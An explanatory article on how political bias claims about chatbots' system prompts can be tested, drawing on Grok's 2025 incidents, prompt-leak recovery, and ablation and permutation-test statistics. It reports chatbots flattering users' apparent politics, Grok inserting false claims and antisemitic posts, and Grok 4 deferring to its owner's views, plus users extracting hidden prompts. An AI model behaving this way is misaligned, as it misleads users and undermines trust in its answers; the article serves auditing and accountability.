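# Claims that a chatbot's instructions bias its answers and images, and how they are tested

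## What the claim asserts and which parts of a chatbot could make it true

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of it. Their developers also give them instructions, some published and some hidden, about tone, safety and contested subjects. Critics say that some of these instructions push answers towards one political side, and that similar ones make image generators force diversity into pictures of people.

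Both political camps make this accusation. US Vice President JD Vance said on December 1, 2026 that the makers of almost every powerful model are progressives who "will embed their worldview" in every response (webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). Four days later, Molloy replied in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* (2026) that Elon Musk, the one developer Vance had exempted, is the one "who's been caught doing it".

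A worldview can get into an answer by several routes, though, and a hidden instruction is only one of them.

### The layers between a question and an answer

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. The resulting base model does little but continue text. Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that a base model asked for the capital of France may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. The developer chooses the training text, which outsiders can inspect for a few open models but generally not for the big commercial ones.

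Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first shows it prompts paired with good answers. Next, people rank several of its answers to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers like the ones they prefer. As Timoneda points out, whoever writes the rules for that ranking has to decide which political questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. OpenAI publishes a rulebook called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution". These are part of a company's stated policy, meaning what it says in public about how its model should behave. Companies usually keep the rankings private.

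When someone types a question, the company, or another developer building on its model, places a system prompt before the user's message. This text directs the model's behaviour, for instance on how to present a political dispute. For this claim, an instruction is any directive the model receives at the time of use, whether in the system prompt or added to the user's request, but not what the model learned in training. Some companies publish their system prompts, and xAI, which makes Grok, promised in May 2025 to do so, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Disclosure of later changes is patchy across the industry, according to *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026).

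Image tools can also use a language model to expand or change the user's request before the image generator receives it, a step called prompt rewriting. A request for "a doctor" might become a request for a doctor of a particular sex and ethnicity. The company controls this step, and a user who sees only the finished picture cannot tell what the rewriting added. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* suggested that overcorrection in training may have caused Google's Gemini to draw historically inaccurate Founding Fathers, but prompt rewriting could have produced the same pictures.

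Many chatbots also search the web or a database and feed the retrieved text to the model along with the question. The company decides which sources to search, but publishers write the text that is retrieved. Users can often see the citations, but these are a poor guide to an answer's politics. Brookings gave two political quizzes to Truth Search, the chatbot of the conservative social network Truth Social. The chatbot repeatedly cited a handful of conservative outlets, yet its answers placed it on the left in both quizzes.

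A chatbot's memory of the user could also bias its answers. In 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a feature that stores personal details across conversations, and most of its rivals followed. Users fill this memory partly without noticing, and outside researchers can see only their own. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers entered opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions on unrelated topics. The answers changed with the politics ChatGPT could infer. When no opinions were entered, the answers most resembled those for left-leaning users.

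Even without stored memory, the conversation itself can slant a chatbot's answers. Human rankers tend to prefer agreeable answers, so post-training teaches models sycophancy, a tendency to fit answers to the views the user seems to hold. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, giving each imaginary user a random political identity that came out in small talk. On abortion, GPT fitted its answers to every user's politics, while Grok did so only for conservatives. A slanted answer in a screenshot may therefore be due in large part to what the user said earlier in the conversation.

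The last layer consists of filters. One classifier can block a request before it reaches the model, and another can alter or withhold the answer before the user sees it. The company, or whoever runs the service, controls these filters, and outsiders see little more than a refusal. Metaxa and Engler run a project that asks models the same questions every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, they recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion, and a week later the rate was back to normal. The cause could have been a new filter, an edited system prompt or noise, and they do not claim to know which.

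The deployed product is the chatbot or image tool that the public uses, made up of the model and its system prompt, filters, search and memory. Researchers often test only the model, querying it through an API, a programming interface that lets software send questions directly, usually without the product's system prompt. Even in tests of the full product, a behaviour is hard to trace to its source. Timoneda writes that developers disclose so little of the process that an outsider usually cannot tell which step was responsible.

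### Five propositions in one accusation

"Hidden instructions make this chatbot biased" bundles together five propositions, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

1. The instruction exists in the deployed product. A published prompt or a leak can support this, if someone can show that the text is the one in use.
2. The instruction changes outputs. Testing this takes an ablation: remove or replace that one instruction, keep everything else the same, and compare the answers.
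3. The change holds across many inputs. Models vary from one try to the next, sometimes wildly. When Brookings put each quiz question three times to Arya, a chatbot from the conservative company Gab, the answers differed on 42.5% of the questions.
4. The change has a direction relative to a named baseline.
5. The company intended it.

The direction of the bias is the hardest part of the claim to test in practice. Slant is a measured tendency of answers to favour one political side. Researchers can judge it only against a baseline, the condition or distribution from which a biased result is supposed to depart. The baseline might be the same model without the instruction, the opinions of the national public, or equal treatment. Researchers check equal treatment with paired prompts, two requests that differ only in the political side or group they concern. For pictures, the corresponding measure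 is demographic skew, the difference between the mix of people in the images and a chosen baseline mix, such as the actual workforce in an occupation.

Testers also have to score the answers. When there are thousands, they often use another language model, known as an LLM judge. Timoneda used two, from different developers, and checked them against human coders. The choice of questionnaire can also reverse the result. In tests by Brookings, Grok had moved clearly to the right on the 62-statement Political Compass Test, but a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center classed it as an "establishment liberal".

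Showing intent requires a different kind of evidence, such as internal documents or a record of decisions. Intent also matters legally. In a proposed policy statement open for comment until July 31, 2026, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, argued that companies that distort outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives" could be deceiving their customers. That wording requires both a purpose and concealment. An instruction could meet the other four conditions but not the intent condition if, for example, an employee added it without approval, which is roughly how xAI explained a change to Grok in May 2025.

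As an example, Vance said that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could no longer report an intruder's race or gender. Even if this happened exactly as he described, one output for one user does not show whether Anthropic had given Claude any instruction on the subject, or whether Claude would do the same for another homeowner.

### Slant without an instruction

A slanted answer does not prove that a chatbot was instructed to give it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides a counterexample. The study asked open models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools, such as one on free childcare for at least three days a week. It used 72 wordings of each statement and collected 30 answers to each.

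One of the models was the base version of OLMo 3, which had been trained to predict text but had no post-training and no system prompt. It leaned the same way as the finished models, which favoured a larger welfare state and stronger environmental protection and opposed restrictive migration policy. Its lean was weaker, and on two of eight policy issues it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Someone who saw only the base model's answers could have blamed a left-leaning instruction, although it had none. A slanted answer on its own therefore does not show that an instruction exists or that it changes anything.

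### Competing explanations of slant

People offer five explanations for the slant, which can all be partly true of the same chatbot but predict different results. Deleting the system prompt should remove the slant if the prompt causes it and leave it in place otherwise.

Deliberate instruction is easiest to defend as an explanation for a chatbot's bias when the prompt is public. Grok's July 2025 prompt, for example, included the instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that one sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. If nobody outside the company has read a chatbot's prompt, the explanation remains a guess.

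Developers can also tilt a model without meaning to, because the people who write the rules and rank the answers share assumptions they don't notice. Vance's talk of an embedded worldview fits this account at least as well as it fits hidden instructions. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) provides some evidence that post-training can introduce a slant. Bladon and Bent gave seven pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version, short scenarios of conflict between two countries and made them choose which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from no measurable preference about China to favouring it at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, the shift matched the developer's home, with Western models moving away from China and most Chinese ones moving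 towards it.

With only seven families, a six-to-one split could be luck (p = 0.125), though the evidence is stronger in a test that also counts the size of the shifts (p = 0.032). Bladon and Bent also concede that base models may have preferences that a forced choice doesn't reveal. The experiment also cannot distinguish an unintended habit from a deliberate policy, since Alibaba may have intended the result.

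*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers a more radical version of this explanation. It argues that the aims of post-training, which the field sums up as making a model helpful, honest and harmless, correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. On that view, a company could produce a left-leaning chatbot just by pursuing its publicly stated goals. The argument depends heavily on how one describes the two political sides, and many conservatives would object to treating honesty or the avoidance of harm as left-wing principles.

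Some evidence supports the training-data explanation. In every corpus that Ceron and colleagues sampled, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.29, although the great majority of documents were neither. The stances in the data correlated closely with the models' stances, at 0.88 on average. But each correlation covers only eight policy issues, and none shows that changing the data would change the model. The most lopsided collections were those that developers assembled specifically for post-training, so explanations that blame the data and those that blame the developers partly overlap.

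These results don't really contradict those of Bladon and Bent. One set concerns domestic policy and the other concerns rivalry between countries. A model could easily pick up a leaning on the first from the web and on the second in post-training.

The explanation most flattering to the companies is that chatbots defer to experts. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that training text reflects an academic consensus that agrees with progressive views on various issues, and Metaxa and Engler cite research in which optimising models for truthfulness produced a left-leaning bias. If a questionnaire codes acceptance of climate science as left-wing, an accurate model will score as left-wing. This explanation works well for questions of fact, but it explains much less about answers on abortion or the right level of taxation, where expertise doesn't settle what people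 disagree about.

Finally, the political centre can move while a chatbot's answers stay the same. Brookings tested seven chatbots in 2025 using the wording of a 2024 study by the researcher David Rozado, and found that the mainstream ones, apart from Grok, had barely changed while politics in Washington had. If the centre moves right, unchanged answers look further left. But those chatbots already leaned left in the earlier tests, so a moving centre could explain a wider gap but not the original lean.

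## What companies say, what the instructions say, and what the product does

To remove an instruction and compare the answers, a tester first has to know what the instruction was. Most chatbots' instructions are hard to find, so people arguing about bias often use evidence that is easier to get instead, such as a company's promise of neutrality or a screenshot of an odd answer.

### Policy, text and output

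Some companies' stated policies are much more detailed than others. Anthropic writes in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that Claude should not offer unsolicited political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. OpenAI has its Model Spec. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), a spokesperson said in October 2026 that the company designs ChatGPT to be objective by default, with no political bias in any direction. xAI's policy is mostly a slogan. Musk calls Grok a "maximally truth-seeking AI", according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), and the company markets it as a "truth-seeking AI companion", a phrase The New Republic found quoted in a footnote to the FTC's policy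 statement.

A chatbot's instructions need not match the company's policy point for point, so nobody can work out the prompt from the policy. Anthropic says it prefers neutral terms, for example, but the political section of the Claude prompt it published in September 2026 has no such instruction. That isn't a sign of bad faith, because Anthropic also trains Claude on its political principles and may rely on training for this principle.

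A chatbot's outputs can differ from both its company's statements and its instructions. Anthropic reports that the system prompt can make a substantial difference to Claude's answers but calls it "not a foolproof method". Anthropic applies the policy on its own platforms but lets businesses that use the API configure Claude to reflect their own views, so a partisan chatbot built on Claude would not necessarily contradict Anthropic's statements.

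### Where the text comes from

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and that some tell the model not to reveal them. Some of the reasons are legitimate, since a secret prompt is harder for attackers to work around and for competitors to copy. But outsiders then have to rely on four sources for the text, which vary a lot in quality.

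The best source for a chatbot's instructions is the text the company itself publishes, because the company is accountable for it and anyone can check it against the product. A dated log of changes makes the text more useful, because critics can match a shift in the answers to a change in the wording. An undated copy is much less useful, since companies can rewrite a prompt at any moment without retraining the model. Neumann and colleagues found that, within months, Anthropic had gone from permitting some sexual or violent creative writing to prohibiting graphic versions of it.

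A published prompt can be incomplete. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks these texts, reports that Claude gave him detailed rules for when it may end a conversation, which appear nowhere in the prompt that Anthropic had published (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison, 2026). Claude attributed the rules to extra blocks of text that the company adds when features such as memory and web search are switched on. Those blocks could matter quite a bit for political questions, since the search block may well affect which sources Claude consults.

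US federal contracts can require vendors to hand over information about their instructions, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI undertake to provide the system prompt in a report on each model, as Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) records. These disclosures could be fuller than anything a company would put on its website, but the public usually can't read them, and the company may have changed the prompt since filing them.

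Users also recover prompts by getting a chatbot to reproduce its instructions, as they did with Gemini's image tool in 2024. This is useful but risky, because a language model can produce a convincing prompt that it never received. Repeating the request helps, since an invented prompt would probably vary between attempts. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison tried several times to recover its instructions and got the same text each time, which persuaded him that it was real.

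The model's behaviour sometimes provides a separate check. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison describes querying GPT-5 through the API in August 2025. It could give the date although he had not supplied it, so OpenAI was apparently adding text to the prompt. Another user, Tommy Hughes, recovered what looked like that text, which set the model's "oververbosity" at 3. Willison could not reproduce the recovery, but when he queried GPT-5 it gave its setting as about 3 out of 10, and similar wording had already leaked from ChatGPT. He judged the text to be probably accurate, which seems fair.

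Repetition doesn't rule out every mistake, though. A chatbot with web search may find an old or unrelated prompt online and return the same text every time, so ten identical recoveries would be no better evidence than one. Willison raised this possibility about Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok 4. Its apparent system prompt might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found by searching. Only the company's confirmation, or a match with its change log, would show whether the recovered prompt was the right one.

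The weakest source is a model's description of its instructions, or its yes-or-no answer about them, as opposed to a copy of the text. A user asked Grok 4 Heavy to display its prompt, got an error message, and asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it. Grok answered "Yes," affirming an explanation the user had supplied. Willison later added in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the cause may have been a display bug that mangled the text's formatting. He uses an OpenAI model to summarise changes in Claude's prompts, in case Claude's own prompt affects its summary.

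### What the companies publish in late 2026

Anthropic publishes the most. It posts dated core prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps and keeps the older versions online. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits it with "industry-leading transparency" for publishing both its behaviour specification and its system prompts. The unpublished material includes the feature blocks and the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. Anthropic can also append reminders to a user's message in the middle of a conversation. The published prompt names six of these, including an "ethics_reminder", but does not give their wording.

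Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, includes political instructions near the end of the prompt. If a user asks for an argument for a position, Claude should make the best case that its defenders would make, present it as theirs, and end with opposing views or disputed facts. It should refuse on grounds of harm only if the position is very extreme, such as one that endangers children. Claude should be cautious about sharing its opinions on contested political topics, though it needn't deny having any, and it may decline to give a one-word answer even if the user demands one. It should also be wary of humour based on stereotypes, "including of majority groups".

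Nothing in this passage favours a party. But Claude has to judge which topics are "currently contested" and which positions are very extreme, and if its judgments lean left or right, it could follow the instructions exactly and still treat the two sides differently. The rule about ending with opposing views covers empirical positions as well as political ones, so someone who asks for the case that vaccines are safe might get a closing paragraph of objections that the evidence doesn't warrant. Only tests of the outputs can show whether either happens.

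Some critics think the balance itself is political. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* describes a line about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions" as a move to align Claude with current political demands in the US. That line comes from a list of traits Anthropic uses in training, not from the system prompt. Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, before the present administration took office. If this line dates from then, it can't have begun as a response to the administration's demands, although Anthropic's decision to publicise it in November 2025 might have been one.

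Instructions outside a prompt's political section can also be political. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two Claude models to comply with US export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic then added a note about the episode to the prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) reproduced in August. Claude is to confirm the facts, give "a fair, accurate account" without personal opinions, look for newer information when it can search, and refer users to Anthropic's own statement for anything further. The wording is neutral enough, but the only source it names is a party to the dispute. Readers can judge this for themselves because the note is public.

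xAI's position is murkier. xAI has a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and log each change to it, with prompts for the Grok assistant and for the @grok account that replies to posts on X. In November 2025 Future of Life Institute listed it as the only company besides Anthropic to disclose the prompts of its leading systems, and SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a software directory, shows the repository still public about a year after its creation. Yet in April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. He may have been discounting a repository that had fallen out of date, or he may have overlooked it. Either way, its existence doesn't guarantee that the text inside it is what Grok currently receives. In October, researchers who were testing Grok's voting recommendations noticed additional hidden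 instructions in some of their requests, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

OpenAI and Google did not disclose the system prompts of ChatGPT and Gemini when Future of Life Institute made its comparison, and Willison's remark suggests that this had not changed by April 2026. Some of OpenAI's instructions for its coding tool Codex are readable, including one against mentioning goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant, but they are little help in investigating ChatGPT's politics. OpenAI has a detailed public policy but no public ChatGPT system prompt to compare it with. For a while in 2025, xAI had roughly the reverse, public instructions without a detailed policy, which is one reason Grok is the best documented case.

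### Grok in 2025

In February 2025, users on X noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources" that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The instruction also appeared in Grok's answers to users. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the line was real. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, and that the company removed it once people pointed it out. He insisted that Musk had not been involved.

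That confirmation makes the textual evidence in the February case unusually clear. The instruction existed, contradicted the promise of a truth-seeking chatbot, and plainly favoured two people. Babuschkin also confirmed that Grok had temporarily refused to use such sources. When Fortune magazine asked Grok about Musk, Grok answered that he does amplify disinformation. This is consistent with the instruction having suppressed criticism, but neither Fortune nor xAI published answers to the same questions with and without it. The public also has only Babuschkin's word on who was responsible.

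In May, Grok began inserting false claims about violence against white South Africans into replies on unrelated subjects. By the next day it seemed to be working normally. xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review to make the change, and it promised tighter checks, closer monitoring and publication of the system prompt on GitHub. It did not say exactly what the employee had changed. The wording that people quote, about accepting "the narrative of 'white genocide'" as real, comes from Grok itself. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* calls Grok an unreliable source because language models make things up.

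Grok's account may well be close to the truth, since it fits the behaviour and Grok's earlier account of the February instruction turned out to be correct. But the evidence that someone made an unauthorised change with this effect is much stronger than the evidence for any particular wording. Grok later gave answers that doubted the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and xAI blamed the same change. Nobody outside the company can check whether one edit explains both behaviours without seeing its text.

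The same article mentions internal documents that Business Insider reviewed, which show that xAI advised its data annotators, who label and rate training material, to mark examples of "woke ideology". A policy like that could bias a chatbot through training, so publishing every system prompt on GitHub would not reveal it.

By July, outsiders could follow changes to the instructions in the public repository. Early that month, xAI added two lines instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that Grok, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, had told one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental". Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI,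 blamed the new wording.

Hansen had real instruction text and a plausible mechanism, which is more than most accusations have. But the report doesn't compare Grok's answers with and without the new lines. Hansen said that Grok had always been further right than its rivals, so one conservative answer doesn't show that the new lines made it more conservative.

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Many people connected this with the "politically incorrect" line. Willison's best guess at the time was that the two new lines had caused the posts. xAI deleted the one about political incorrectness on July 9.

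xAI's own explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces, was different. Late on July 7, the company said, it had updated code upstream of the model, meaning code that prepares the material Grok receives. The update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. To find the culprits, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations" and settled on three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

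Two of those three lines have no political content. But according to xAI, the instruction to match a thread's tone led Grok to echo any hatred already in the thread. A reviewer checking the prompt for political bias would probably have passed that instruction, which is a good reason to test instructions instead of just reading them.

Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. If xAI's explanation is right, outsiders had been examining a different prompt from the one Grok was using, and Willison's guess about the cause was wrong. He recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, because the manual process was "clearly not adequate for the job".

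xAI published only the conclusion of its ablations. It gave no count of bad replies with and without each line, and it had an obvious interest in blaming a stray piece of code. There is also an objection that even a perfect ablation would not answer. The programmer Ian Bicking pointed out that a small change to the system prompt doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. If so, the old instructions may have triggered the behaviour while xAI's training left Grok unusually easy to trigger.

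Neumann and colleagues mistakenly write that xAI attributed the July hate speech to "unauthorized changes" to the prompt. xAI gave that explanation for the May incident, and in July it blamed its own software update. The difference matters for judging intent, because the May explanation involves a person who wanted a particular result, while the July explanation involves a mistake.

The last episode came with the release of Grok 4 that same week. Users who asked it about Israel and Palestine, abortion or immigration saw in its log of working steps that it was searching X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that several people, including Willison, reproduced this. The system prompt contained no instruction to do so, and on contentious topics it directed Grok to find sources "representing all parties and stakeholders".

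Willison suspected that Grok "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so treated Musk's opinions as a guide to its own. xAI gave nearly the same explanation in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said that when someone asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave longer answers that drew on a range of sources.

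xAI first added a comment to the prompt saying that this was not the desired policy and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. On July 15 it added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. So the company used an instruction to counter a slant that, by its own account, no instruction had caused.

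### Four combinations of instruction and effect

A suspicious instruction may not change a chatbot's answers, and a suspicious pattern in the answers may have another cause. Within a few months, Grok provided examples of both, as well as of an instruction that did change its answers and a pattern that did come from an instruction.

xAI admitted that the February line and the old lines that came back in July were in Grok's instructions, and that they affected its answers. Companies rarely admit both. Without an admission, outsiders have to test the instructions themselves, as the New York Times later did with Grok's published prompts.

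Instructions that have no effect get less attention, perhaps because they are less newsworthy. Grok 4 had been told to seek out sources from all parties but often searched for Musk's posts anyway. A critic who had read only the prompt would have expected balanced answers. In a milder example, Anthropic tested two Claude models in 2025 with a system prompt that told them, among other things, to try to represent multiple perspectives where people disagree. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Many of the test questions asked for one side of an argument, so these figures don't show that the models disobeyed, but they do show that the wording of an instruction can't tell us how often the requested behaviour will occur.

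An alarming instruction can be just as ineffective. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on July 9, but did not include it among the three lines it blamed for the antisemitic posts, and on July 12 the company added a similar permission to the prompt. The deleted line may have shifted Grok's answers on other subjects, but little besides the timing suggests that it caused the "MechaHitler" posts.

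Grok 4's searches for Musk's views are the clearest case of an effect without an instruction. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because it covers only the instructions people have seen, and that same week xAI had admitted that Grok's account on X had been running on instructions missing from its repository. A hidden order to consult Musk is still unlikely, for two reasons. The searches depended on small changes in phrasing, which fits a model interpreting the word "you" better than a blanket order. xAI's explanation was also embarrassing, since it amounted to saying that the model had deferred to the owner without being told to.

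The remaining cases have neither an instruction nor an effect. When someone asked Grok 4 for the best type of mango, it answered without looking up Musk. If it had looked him up for that question too, its other searches for him would have suggested a fault in the search tool rather than a political habit. People rarely share screenshots of ordinary answers, so a collection of screenshots can't show how often a chatbot behaves normally.

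## Comparing answers with and without an instruction

An ablation keeps the model, questions and settings the same and changes only the instruction. If the tester chooses the questions in advance and counts every answer, it also avoids the main problem with screenshots.

### How the experiment works

Each answer needs a slant score. In the simplest scheme, an answer that gives only the left's side of an issue scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. For each question, the tester averages the scores with the instruction and subtracts the average without it. The effect of the instruction is the mean of those differences:

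$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\left(\bar{s}_{q,\text{with}} - \bar{s}_{q,\text{without}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $\bar{s}_q$ is the mean score of the answers to question $q$. If every question gets the same number of answers, the effect is the mean score with the instruction minus the mean score without it.

The result depends on which questions the testers ask. Suppose an instruction pushes answers on tax to the right and answers on abortion to the left. Its average effect could be close to zero on a questionnaire that covers both, and large on one about tax alone. Testers should therefore say which questions they used and publish the difference for each.

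"Without the instruction" can also mean either with one sentence deleted from the system prompt or with the whole prompt removed. Deleting one sentence measures its effect alongside the rest of the prompt. Removing the whole prompt measures the combined effect of everything in it, so testers can't attribute the result to any particular line.

A model chooses its words partly at random, so single answers with and without the instruction could differ by chance. Testers therefore usually ask each question several times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls it, because this changes the behaviour being tested. On a true-or-false question, a model that picks "true" 60% of the time at the normal setting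 will pick it every time at temperature zero, so the results would no longer show that the preference was slight.

The order of the requests can also distort the comparison. Companies can update a model without notice. If the tester collects all the answers with the instruction on Monday and all the others on Tuesday, an update on Monday night will look like an effect of the instruction. Sending the two kinds of request in random order spreads any such change over both.

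Adding an instruction also makes the prompt longer, which might affect the answers regardless of the instruction's content. Testers can check for this by adding a third condition with a neutral instruction of the same length. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, ran this check on one model, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1. They gave it a 228-word description of a "Reflective Inquirer" with no political content, and its position moved by 3.94 points on a political map whose two scales each run from 0 to 100. Four politically extreme descriptions of similar length moved it by 37.78 points on average, so length explained little of their effect. But a company's one-line instruction may have a much smaller effect than an extreme persona, in which case a 4-point shift from neutral text would matter.

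### A worked example

In an invented example, a tester asks a chatbot 30 political questions and collects five answers to each with an instruction and five without it, for 150 answers per condition. The share of answers that give only the left's side is 60% with the instruction and 40% without it, so the effect is 20 percentage points.

The tester also needs to know how far luck could have produced that figure. One way is to treat all 300 answers as independent. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the error due to chance, is then

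$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{150} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{150}} \approx 0.057,$$

or 5.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 9 to 31 points, which looks like solid evidence.

The other way is to treat the question as the unit. The tester calculates one difference for each of the 30 questions and looks at how much the differences vary. Suppose their standard deviation is 50 points because the instruction has a large effect on some questions and none, or the opposite effect, on others. The standard error is then $50/\sqrt{30}$, or 9.1 points. With only 30 differences, the 95% interval extends 2.05 standard errors either way, from about 1 to 39 points, so the same answers now barely rule out an effect of zero.

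The second calculation is the right one for drawing conclusions about political questions in general. If the instruction has an unusually strong effect on one question about abortion, all five answers to that question will tend to show it, and a sixth would add little. Miller makes the same point about pooling repeated answers. In real tests that contained groups of related questions, he found that the correct standard error could be three times the naive one.

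The first calculation in the example goes wrong because the instruction's effect varies from question to question. If the 30 differences varied only by luck, their standard deviation would be at most about 31 points, but it is 50. Another 30 questions might well have given a different average.

Even with an unlimited number of answers to each of the 30 questions, the standard error could not fall below about 7.2 points. Adding 30 new questions, with five answers each, would lower it to 6.5 points if the new questions varied as much as the original ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between answers to the same question prediction noise and the variation between questions data noise. In the tests of ability that he analysed, prediction noise was usually larger when he compared two models on the same questions, so repeated answers were often worth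 collecting. Testers can find out which is larger in their case from a small trial run.

However, Wang points out that data noise doesn't matter to someone who cares only about a particular set of questions. A critic who says only that an instruction changed the answers to these 30 questions could fairly use the 5.7 points, or slightly less. But critics usually mean that the instruction biases the chatbot on politics in general, and that claim requires the wider interval. Even the wider interval is valid only if the 30 questions resemble a random sample of political questions, which few questionnaires do.

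Thirty is also a small sample. Calculations like these usually rely on the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on it when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. Even if the method is valid, an interval that starts at 1 point is weak evidence, and a sensible tester would add questions before announcing a result.

### Detecting a change by shuffling

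A permutation test needs neither the theorem nor a slant score. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) adapted one to check whether someone has changed a chatbot's system prompt. They asked a model a handful of open questions several times under each of two prompts. They then used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the average lists for the two prompts were.

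They then shuffle the answers to each question randomly between the two groups, measure the similarity again, and repeat this many times. If the prompts make no difference, the original similarity should be close to the shuffled ones. If it is lower than almost all of them, the change of prompt probably affected the answers. Because they shuffle only within questions, a hard or unusual question can't produce a false result.

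Some of the altered prompts were crude, such as telling the model that it was a Christian who believed in the truth of the Bible. Others told the model that it believed in a conspiracy theory and should let that belief guide its answers without mentioning it. The researchers also altered the prompt xAI had published for Grok 4. Across all experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 altered prompts and raised false alarms in 5 of 196 comparisons where the prompt had not changed.

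Those unchanged pairs are a useful control because they show how often the method reports a difference when nothing has changed. Most political tests would benefit from a similar control. However, the test does not measure political direction. An instruction to write shorter sentences could trigger it as easily as an instruction to favour a party, so auditors can use it to decide when to investigate but not to predict what they will find.

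### Instructions written by researchers

Bućan and colleagues tested how far a system prompt can move a model's politics. They wrote 12 personas, at three strengths for each of four positions: economic left, economic right, social libertarian and social authoritarian. Each persona replaced the system prompt with a description of the model's beliefs, 70 to 250 words long. They then asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, how far they agreed with 70 political statements, ten times under each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 answers.

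The persona explained 88% of the variance in the answers on the economic scale and 93% on the social scale, while the choice of model explained 2.5% and 0.7%. Based on these figures, the choice of model seems to hardly matter.

Bućan and colleagues say the first pair of figures is "partly by construction", because they designed the personas to span the political range. Extreme instructions produce a wide spread of answers, which is then attributed to the instructions. They maintain that the small share for the models is a real finding, since a model whose answers stayed the same under every persona would have raised it. That is only partly right, because the models' share also shrinks when the personas add more variance to the total. If differences between models contribute 4 units of variance, they make up 40% of the total when the personas contribute 6 units and under 3% when the personas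 contribute 150. An audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, which the study cites, kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire instead, and the model explained more than 90% of the variance.

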